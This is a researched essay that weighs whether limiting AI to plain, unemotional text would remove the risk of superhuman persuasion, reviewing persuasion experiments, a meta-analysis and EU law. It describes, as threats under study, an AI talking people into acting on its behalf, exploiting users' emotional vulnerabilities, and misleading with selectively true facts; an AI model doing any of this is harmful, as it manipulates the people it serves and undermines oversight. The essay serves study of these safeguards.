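# Would plain, unemotional text remove the risk of superhuman AI persuasion?

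## What would the restriction remove, and why might it be expected to work?

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems change what their users believe. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One concern is that a persuasive chatbot could sway voters. Another is about control of AI itself, because a system with no means of acting in the world could talk people into acting for it, as Tadepalli points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). One proposed safeguard is to let such a system communicate only in plain, unemotional writing, with no voice, face or personality.

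Take a town that is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on a residential road from 30 to 20 miles per hour, and a chatbot whose job is to win support for the change. It could write this:

> You mentioned that your daughter walks to school along Mill Road, and I keep thinking about her at that crossing. I care about you both. Please back the 20 limit, so that a driver who sees her late still has room to stop.

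Or it could write this:

> A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 23 metres to stop, while at 20 mph it needs about 12 metres. A driver who first sees a child 15 metres ahead can therefore stop in time at 20 mph but not at 30 mph.

Both messages rest on the same argument, that slower cars can stop in time. The safeguard would block the personal appeal and allow the list.

### Channel, style and the reader's own feelings

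The proposal restricts both the channel and the style of communication. A text-only system communicates only in writing, with no voice, face, video or physical presence. Affect-free output has no emotional language, expressed feelings, warmth or appeals to the reader's emotions ("affect" is the psychologist's word for feeling). Either restriction could exist without the other, since a speaking assistant could read the stopping distances aloud in a flat voice, and a text-only chatbot could write the appeal about the daughter.

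In research that MIT Sloan describes, when consultants questioned a language model's recommendations, the model responded with a large number of supporting statistics. If they pushed further, it switched to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its original conclusion. A rule allowing only text would have changed nothing, because the exchanges were already written. A rule against emotional language would have removed the apologies and flattery but left the statistics.

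Unemotional text can also provoke emotion in the reader. A parent who lives on Mill Road may find the list of stopping distances frightening, although it contains no emotional words. A rule about style cannot prevent that fear unless it also forbids the subject. Preventing it may not be desirable either, since the fear may be a sensible response to the facts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account.

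Neither restriction requires the model to be accurate. A truth constraint, an instruction or training rule that the model make only accurate claims, is a separate safeguard. Without one, a model that avoids emotional language could still give false stopping distances.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the meaning of "superhuman"

Definitions of persuasion vary in breadth. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word for any attempt to shape someone's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist, and they include both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, keeps the word for the rational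 kind, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and says manipulation deceives them instead. The broader definition is more useful here because the proposal is about which kinds of influence would survive the restriction.

The definitions do not separate manipulation from rational persuasion by whether a message appeals to emotion or to facts. Misrepresentation counts as manipulation whatever its tone, and an honest appeal to a parent's concern for a child may give the parent a good reason. Real conversations also mix manipulation and rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session, and they concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

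Superhuman persuasion means changing people's beliefs or actions reliably more than the best human persuaders can. A claim of superhuman persuasion means little unless it specifies the task and the humans used for comparison. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes four rough levels of ability: the median person, the median professional at a professional task (such as a salesperson making sales), the best humans at their own specialities, and systems meaningfully better than those people in several important respects. Beating a random member of the public in an argument about speed limits is far below the highest level.

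The idea of superhuman AI persuasion became widely known through Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman in general intelligence. Researchers have since tested part of this prediction and found that AI can out-persuade expert humans in short text conversations. By October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover. Burtell and Woodside likewise leave intent out of their definition of persuasion, since a system may change its users' beliefs without anyone having designed it to. This is a point in favour of a rule about style, because it would apply whether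 or not anybody meant to persuade, and inspectors could check text for warmth more easily than they could establish a company's motives.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with a common design. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after a written conversation. The researchers measured agreement each time by averaging ratings on three scales from 0 to 100.

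The change between the two ratings would be a poor measure by itself, because people's answers drift when they answer a question twice. So the researchers assign some participants at random to a control group. In the 2026 experiments the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is then:

average rating after the persuasive conversation − average rating after the control conversation

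Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 52. The persuasion group gained 11 points, but 2 of those would have appeared anyway, so the effect is 9 percentage points. The researchers also adjust for each participant's starting attitude, which makes the estimate more precise.

An average shift of 9 points could mean that everybody moved by 9, or that most people stayed put while a few changed sides. The figure also relies on self-reports, and participants might want to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues address this by contacting people again months later, reasoning that answers given only to please would be unlikely to produce a lasting difference. They also measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. One percentage point in that measure is an average of one extra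 penny per person, so the donation figures cannot be compared directly with the attitude figures.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a conversation persuasive by instructing the model to use one of eight randomly assigned strategies. An information prompt told it to persuade with facts and evidence, and a storytelling prompt told it to share personal experiences and tell compelling stories. These prompts resemble the two messages about Mill Road. However, the information prompt did not forbid warmth, so a model following it could be friendly as well as factual. Its results are therefore good evidence about how far facts persuade, but only indirect evidence about what removing emotion would do.

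The same researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which are statements specific enough to check, whether true or false. "At 20 mph a car needs about 12 metres to stop" counts as one, but "Our streets should feel safe" doesn't. The number of such claims in a conversation is its claim density. A language model did the counting, and its counts for a sample of 198 messages agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1). Throughput is the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, which depends on how long its messages are and how quickly it replies. Requiring affect-free output would not limit claim density or throughput.

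### Why removing emotion looks promising

Many warnings about persuasive AI concern emotional manipulation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has predicted that AI systems will become emotionally smarter than people and that "they'll be better at emotionally manipulating people", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*. An article from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) describes a system that could detect whether a user is lonely, vulnerable or angry and adjust its approach to exploit that state, or even cultivate it first. Vendors suggest that their products can read emotion from voice patterns, facial expressions or text. If both users and the system could only type, the system would lose access to voices and faces.

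These warnings are seldom about emotion alone, however. Hinton added that anyone who debated such a system about anything would lose, and that the models had learned to manipulate by predicting the next word in documents from the web. At least part of that skill is skill in argument. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 233-participant experiment designed around the danger that AI might exploit cognitive biases as well as emotional vulnerabilities. A drily worded number can trigger a bias such as fearing a loss more than valuing an equal gain. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) lists perceived empathy among the things that make language models persuasive, along with vocabulary and the ability to provide tangible resources in seconds. Unemotional text would remove the empathy but leave most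 of the rest.

A stronger reason for the restriction is that people become attached to systems that behave like people, and someone could later use that attachment to influence them. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose designers optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. According to an in-house study, its sessions averaged 23 exchanges, against nine in text conversations between humans. Users of Replika, another companion chatbot, quickly began sharing intimate details of their lives. A companion that people trust could recommend a restaurant that pays for the mention, or cast doubt on a candidate after a televised debate. A system that had no persona and expressed no affection would seem much less likely to gain that kind of trust.

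For this purpose, the style restriction probably matters more than the channel. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that generate text and report scholars' worries that human-like output leads users to rely on them too much or become emotionally dependent on them. They aim to provide a basis for interventions that make the output less human-like. In the speed-limit example, that would mean deleting "I keep thinking about her" and "I care about you both", which are claims to an inner life.

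There is also a theoretical argument for the restriction. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed a dual-process theory, in which people change their attitudes by two routes. On the central route, a person thinks about the arguments and judges whether they are any good. On the peripheral route, the person gives the arguments little thought and relies on cues, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. A supporter of the restriction can argue that a warm voice, a friendly face and a sympathetic persona are all peripheral cues, and that without them the reader has little left to respond to except the argument. The reader would then judge the argument itself, and weak arguments should fail.

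The argument is weakest where it assumes that people always process facts by the central route. The two routes describe how a person processes a message, and a person can process a list of facts lazily. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of arguments may serve as a cue to the strength of a case. A reader who sees thirty statistics may conclude that the case is strong without weighing any of them. They also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of objections. The theory therefore supports removing emotional cues only if people will assess the plain text that remains.

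### What European law restricts

EU law already addresses some of these concerns. *Article 5* of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met, including that significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A companion ban covers AI that exploits certain human vulnerabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets both bans as meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

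*Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act on the European Commission's website, gives audio, image and video stimuli as examples of subliminal components. A text-only system could not produce those. But the test in Article 5 is what a technique does to a person's decision, so tone alone does not determine whether a message is banned. The warm appeal about Mill Road might be lawful. An unemotional message with falsified figures could fall under the ban if it were likely to cause serious enough harm.

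So the law stops well short of the restriction's assumption that a superhuman persuader would be safe if it wrote only neutral prose. People who warn about emotion imply this but do not spell it out. TechRadar comes fairly close when it suggests that regulators might police AI for emotional intent, but only in addition to policing factual accuracy. Some people reject the assumption altogether. The LessWrong post *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* advises readers to minimise their direct use of chatbots "and other text-based AI", which treats text itself as the hazard.

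### What would have to be true

For the restriction to neutralise the risk, and not merely reduce it, three things must hold together.

The restriction would work only if persuasion depends mainly on emotion. If the list of stopping distances persuades readers about as much as the personal appeal does, deleting the appeal achieves little. Experiments can test this fairly directly by comparing how well emotional and factual messages persuade, if they include the settings where emotion is most likely to matter, such as long relationships with an AI companion.

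For the restriction to remove the risk, factual argument must be harmless. El-Sayed and colleagues give a counterexample in which someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A persuader can create such gaps on purpose. The list about Mill Road omits longer bus journeys and the cost of enforcement, and a reader who sees only that list may misjudge the proposal. Selective disclosure means reporting only the true evidence that favours one conclusion, and paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) lists selectively true but misleading facts separately from emotional manipulation, so a rule against emotional manipulation would still allow them.

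Finally, for the restriction to work, a capable system must be unable to regain the lost persuasive power through the text that the rule still permits. This condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns systems more capable than any that researchers have tested. A system barred from expressing sympathy can still write more, reply faster, choose evidence to suit the reader and raise the subject again the next day.

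## How persuasive is AI when it can only type?

Most experiments on AI persuasion have used text, so researchers have already tested the text-only half of the proposed restriction. Until about 2025, the results suggested that language models limited to text were about as persuasive as humans. In experiments since then, with longer conversations and stronger human opponents, AI has been clearly more persuasive.

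### The early evidence

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools the results of experiments that compared AI directly with human persuaders to produce one estimate. Seven studies from 2023 to 2025 were suitable, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons.

These studies measured persuasion in different ways. Most asked for ratings on a five-point scale, one used a scale from 0 to 100, and one counted how often people did what the persuader wanted. To put the results in a common unit, Hölbling and colleagues converted each one into a number called Hedges' g:

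g = (average outcome with AI − average outcome with humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose residents' ratings of the 20 mph limit have a standard deviation of 25 points. If residents who talked to an AI ended up 5 points more favourable than those who talked to a human, g would be 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2, before a minor correction for small samples.

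The pooled value was 0.02, or a difference of half a point in this example, so AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

That average covers very different experiments. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results came from real differences between the studies, and the rest from chance. In one study, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote short messages in favour of vaccination. In another, a later model from Anthropic tried to influence people's answers to a quiz. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message with no conversation, and in five of those the message was under 200 words.

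It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. When Hölbling and colleagues examined the model, the topic and the format one at a time, none had a statistically significant effect. When they examined all three together, AI did better relative to human persuaders in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But that analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and it ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4. The researchers warn that it may fit the data too closely to be trusted.

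They also noticed that the human messages were typically more vivid and personal, while the AI messages relied more on analysis and information. So AI seems to have been about as persuasive as humans while writing less emotionally.

Few of these early comparisons provide much evidence about experts. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* is an exception. It compared political messages by GPT-4 with messages by human persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages had about as much effect as the experts' overall, and more on some issues.

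Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another participant for a live, ten-minute typed debate on an American social or political question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each side made an opening case, answered the other's arguments and then concluded. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

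Only GPT-4 with these personal details clearly did better than an ordinary human opponent. It raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side by 81%, with a wide confidence interval of 26% to 161%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This means that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, it raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance. The same details did not measurably help human debaters.

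Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues at first concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but their *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. Once corrected, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added an average of only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Personal details therefore probably explain little of AI's persuasive power, at least when they consist of a short profile.

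In the debates, Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the human debaters wrote more. GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and facts, while the humans told more stories and expressed more support and trust. Participants who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times in four. It still did at least as well as the humans.

### Why a conversation persuades more than a message

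Someone writing a leaflet about a lower speed limit on Mill Road has to guess what will worry readers. If a resident tells a chatbot that the lower limit will slow down the bus, the chatbot can answer that objection directly and skip the points the resident already accepts. It can do this without emotional words, so a rule against emotional language would not remove this advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured this advantage in 2025. Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words from a model, while others talked with the same model. With GPT-4o, the conversation shifted attitudes by 2.94 points more than the message did, which the researchers report as 41% more persuasive. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message shifted attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more than that, making it 52% more persuasive. Smaller studies had not found this advantage,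 but these experiments had enough participants to measure it fairly precisely.

The experiments do not show how much of the advantage came from answering objections. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, so the people in them also saw much more material than people who read a 200-word message. A longer message might have narrowed the gap.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of format in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*. They presented five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact, as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Everyone assigned to the same topic saw the same facts. Participants rated the chatbot best, and talking to it made the topic seem more important to them.

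This suggests that interaction helps even when the facts stay the same, but the evidence is modest because it relies on people's own impressions, which in this study were a poor guide to what they had learned. People who played the game reported learning less than essay readers did, yet they scored higher on a quiz a day later. The chatbot was also friendlier than the essay. When one participant planned to spend the savings from taking the bus on a laptop and a phone, it replied, "That's an awesome way to use the extra money!" Some of the chatbot's appeal may have come from this enthusiasm, which unemotional text would lack.

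The extra effect of a conversation may not last, either. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their first experiment a month later and found remaining effects of 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message. The immediate advantage would matter most when people act straight away, for example by signing a petition at the end of the chat.

Format may help explain why the early studies found so little difference between AI and humans. In the meta-analysis, GPT-3.5 appears only as a writer of short messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues put it into persuasive conversations in 2025, it shifted attitudes by 8.5 points, the same as GPT-4o in that experiment. This old model may have been more persuasive than its short messages suggested, so weaker models may not fully explain the early results.

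### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest human opponents so far took part in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Three of the four experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations.

For the attitude experiments, the researchers built a website that matched people in real time. Each participant rated one of ten UK policy stances, and the website then connected them at random with an AI or a human persuader. Nobody told participants which it was. The two sides typed in turn, for at most ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o.

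The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. All had an information prompt, the most persuasive strategy in the 2025 experiments. The 2026 experiments ended in May, so the results do not cover models released after that.

The weakest human opponents were 132 laypeople from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They had no preparation, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus.

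The researchers held a tournament before the main experiment to find more talented amateurs. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers on the same website, in 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI, and 87 took part. The idea came from research on forecasting, where tournaments have identified "superforecasters" who consistently predict events better than their peers.

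The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions. Debaters seemed likely to do well because they train to assemble large amounts of evidence quickly. The debaters voted for the ten policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and the researchers paid them to study the issues beforehand.

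Finally, 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. Half of them had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers.

All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. A debater who matched the AI would have earned £15 a conversation, but debaters in the first experiment averaged about £8.50.

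Hackenburg and colleagues report the following results, with persuasive effects in percentage points relative to the control group:

| Human group | Preparation | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 4 days' notice and 13 tournament conversations | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
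| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research and about 5 practice conversations | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points, over 50% more than the debaters did. Chance could not plausibly explain its lead over any of the groups. Its smallest lead, over the debaters, had a confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points.

These leads are also large compared with the earlier evidence. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the example above, a lead of 4.6 points would equal a g of about 0.18, and a lead of 8.2 points would equal a g of about 0.33. Both are well above the meta-analysis's upper limit of 0.09.

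Skill helped, but the differences between the human groups were fairly small, and no group came close to the AI. The tournament winners beat the random laypeople by 2.5 points. The debaters had years of competitive experience, paid research time and their own choice of topics, but they beat the tournament winners by only about one point. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners.

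### Coaching and individual talent

Board game players have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuaders could do the same. For their second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. At any point in an old transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They then argued the same issues again.

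The debaters did change their approach. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, and the confidence interval, from −0.5 to 2.5, includes no improvement at all. The coached debaters had the largest effect of any human group, 9.7 points, and still trailed the AI by 4.1. (Before coaching, the gap was 6.0 points when measured only against the AI conversations in the same experiment. The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across all three attitude experiments.)

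A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, who matter most to any claim of superhuman persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, which gave 318 estimates for 275 people because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

A typical layperson held only about eight conversations and a typical debater about 18, so an individual's raw average could be high or low by luck. The researchers therefore used a standard statistical method that pulls each estimate towards the average for the person's group. Because this makes extreme scores less likely to appear, they also repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.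 There is therefore no sign in the data of a hidden group of humans who could match the AI, although each person held too few conversations for the study to reliably identify a single exceptional individual.

### Did people change sides?

Because an average shift can hide how many people changed sides, Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at participants who had initially opposed the policy. After the conversation, 48% of those who talked to the AI supported the policy, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. Some of these people may have started just below the middle of the scale, where a small shift counts as changing sides, but the AI still persuaded a larger share of opponents than humans did.

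The AI's lead was also larger among people who were less supportive at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial support, and 3.7 for someone three quarters of the way up. Part of this difference arises because a person who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about an issue than among those who knew more (7.0 points against 5.4).

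The lead appeared on all ten policies, where it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly all of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined.

### Limits of the comparison

The participants were paid volunteers in online research. People who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger on a website might respond differently. Many participants returned for several sessions, but the AI's lead was already present in participants' first sessions, so practice with the experiment doesn't explain it.

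Persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. Much written persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as friends discussing an election or a doctor writing to a patient. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. In the Mill Road example, a chatbot might out-argue a visiting campaigner but still have less influence than the neighbour across the street.

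The website made the task harder for humans in some ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent AI-generated messages, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. They had to write every message from scratch during the conversation, whereas a campaign worker would normally have prepared answers to common objections and could paste them in. These restrictions matter because speed and length seem to account for much of the AI's lead. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

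The canvassers and debaters were also working outside their usual setting, since debaters usually speak to judges and canvassers usually talk to people face to face. Typing removes a human persuader's voice and presence as well as the AI's. The results show that AI beats these experts at typed conversation, but not that it beats them at their usual work. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, some of whom might do better.

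AI has outperformed champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament at changing strangers' attitudes to UK policies in typed conversations of about 15 minutes. On this evidence, AI is superhuman at that specific task, although people in professions not yet tested could still prove more persuasive. It did this without a voice, a face or a body, so the proposed restriction to text would not by itself make AI a weak persuader.

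### Text-only, but not affect-free

These experiments do not test the other half of the restriction. The AI's messages were text-only, but they were not strictly affect-free.

In their 2025 information prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to "focus on building a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". But they also told it to act as a canvasser and respond authentically to what the user said, which left room for warmth. The 2026 experiments used the same information-based strategy, and the researchers did not require the AI to sound neutral.

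Participants may have noticed some warmth. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the donation experiment, where the AI had different instructions, participants rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. This does not prove that friendly language made the AI more persuasive, because people may give a partner a higher rating for empathy when its arguments impressed them. To test this, researchers would need to have the same model argue the same case with and without the friendly language.

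## Does text persuade less when the emotion is taken out?

In the closest test, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that talking with an AI chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, as Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) describes. This might be because the chatbot gives good evidence, or because it is patient and friendly with people who expect ridicule.

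*Just the facts* reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. 1,297 people talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the debunking conversation. The researchers told some participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and asked others to debate it. In other versions, GPT-4 either offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade or kept its explanations short. Conspiracy beliefs fell in all of these versions. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without using counterevidence. Rand told Nieman Lab that the debunking worked just as well without attempts to build rapport.

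Of the GPT-4 tactics examined, only those based on reasoning could account for the change in belief to a statistically significant degree. The overwhelming majority of participants who felt persuaded credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach.

These results suggest that facts persuade more than friendliness does, but friendliness may still add something. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 people, which is enough to detect that debunking still works but could be too few to detect a modest loss of persuasive power. A model can also sound friendly while supplying information without trying to persuade, so even the purely informational version may still have carried some emotion.

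Facts may also be unusually effective against conspiracy theories, because people who believe one usually have specific reasons that evidence can address. But a dispute about the speed limit on Mill Road is partly about how to weigh a child's safety against a driver's time, and statistics can't settle that.

Besides facts, prompting people to reflect can also weaken conspiracy beliefs. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and afterwards they held it with less conviction. A question such as "How would you know if this were wrong?" doesn't need emotional language either, so the proposed restriction would allow it.

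### Political persuasion without facts

Elections are a harder test because voters have strong loyalties and mixed reasons for their choices. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe experiments, run before national elections in Canada and Poland, in which some models had to argue without facts.

In the Canadian experiment, 1,530 people rated their preference between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a short conversation with a model that promoted one of the two. Lin and colleagues measured the gap between people who had talked to the pro-Poilievre model and people who had talked to the pro-Carney model. This gap combines the effects of two models arguing in opposite directions, so it is not comparable with effects measured against a neutral control group.

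In Canada, the gap was 10.0 points with the usual instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Removing the facts reduced it by 5.9 points, to about 4.2. In Poland, where 2,118 people took part, the gap was 9.9 points with the usual instructions, and removing the facts reduced it by 7.7, to about 2.2. PsyPost reports that the gap shrank by more than half, which is right for Canada but understates the drop in Poland.

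The models that argued without facts were still pleasant to talk to, but their messages persuaded people much less than the factual ones. One model compared the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener who would keep it healthy. Another wrote that Poilievre's plans would let people "breathe easier". These messages resemble the personal appeal about Mill Road with the stopping distances left out.

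However, the researchers told the models to avoid rationality, critical thinking and any other persuasion based on reasons, as well as facts. The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning together matter a great deal, but not how much each contributes. The loss of persuasiveness was less consistent for voting intentions than for preferences. In Poland, the models' effect on people's stated choice for the first round of voting did not differ significantly between the strategies.

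Another condition in the Polish experiment comes closer to the proposed restriction. Lin and colleagues told some models to stay fact-based but not to respond to the participant's concerns, arguments or background, or adjust their tone to the participant's reactions. Two language models then rated which strategies appeared in each conversation. The restricted models did less empathic listening, rapport-building and storytelling than the usual ones.

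The gap between the two candidates' groups was 1.6 points smaller in this condition, at about 8.4 instead of 9.9. So removing much of the warmth and all deliberate tailoring seems to have reduced the models' persuasiveness far less than removing the facts did. But the confidence interval for the change runs from a 6.0-point decrease to a 2.9-point increase, so the true reduction could be substantial.

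This result also fits the small effect of personalisation in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods, the simplest of which gave the model a participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others added details such as age, party and trust in AI, and used them to train the model or to select its replies. No method added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect. An unemotional system could use personal data to choose its facts, but these experiments suggest that it would gain little.

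### Eight strategies compared

The same 2025 experiments, with 76,977 responses, provide the largest comparison of persuasive strategies. One of the eight prompts, the basic prompt, only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy gained or lost relative to that prompt. The last two columns cover only the final experiment, which used the most recent models.

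| Strategy | What the researchers told the model to do | Difference from basic prompt, all experiments | Difference from basic prompt, final experiment | Claims per conversation, final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, evidence and expert opinion | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
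| Social norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories with emotional details | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the issue to the person's values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out and validate the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt shifted attitudes by 10.60 points relative to the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. A prompt telling the model to include emotional details in its stories was no more persuasive than the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which require the model to attend closely to the other person's values or feelings, were less persuasive than using no strategy.

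Deep canvassing still had an average effect of about 6.8 points, nearly two thirds of the information prompt's. A model can therefore persuade people fairly well with a strategy built around listening, although the deep canvassing prompt also allowed facts once the model understood the person's view. Asking questions first may have put deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because the conversations averaged only seven turns and the questions left less time to argue.

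The information prompt asked for facts and discouraged emotional appeals, but it also told the model to present information "clearly and authoritatively", so the authoritative tone might explain some of the prompt's success. The experiment does show that a model can follow an instruction to avoid emotional appeals and still be the most persuasive of the eight.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not conclude that stories and empathy are weak in general. People may respond less to empathy from a machine, in which case the same strategies could work better for a human. In their 2026 experiments, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied mainly on information. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies, so each may have used the one they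 were best at.

All of these figures describe attitudes. Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act.

### How closely does persuasion follow the number of claims?

The information prompt may have done so well because it produced by far the most fact-checkable claims, as shown in the last column of the table. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each prompt with participants' average attitude afterwards. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points, so ten more would correspond to about 3 points.

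Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, meaning the combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation. Among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained for general use, it explained 75%.

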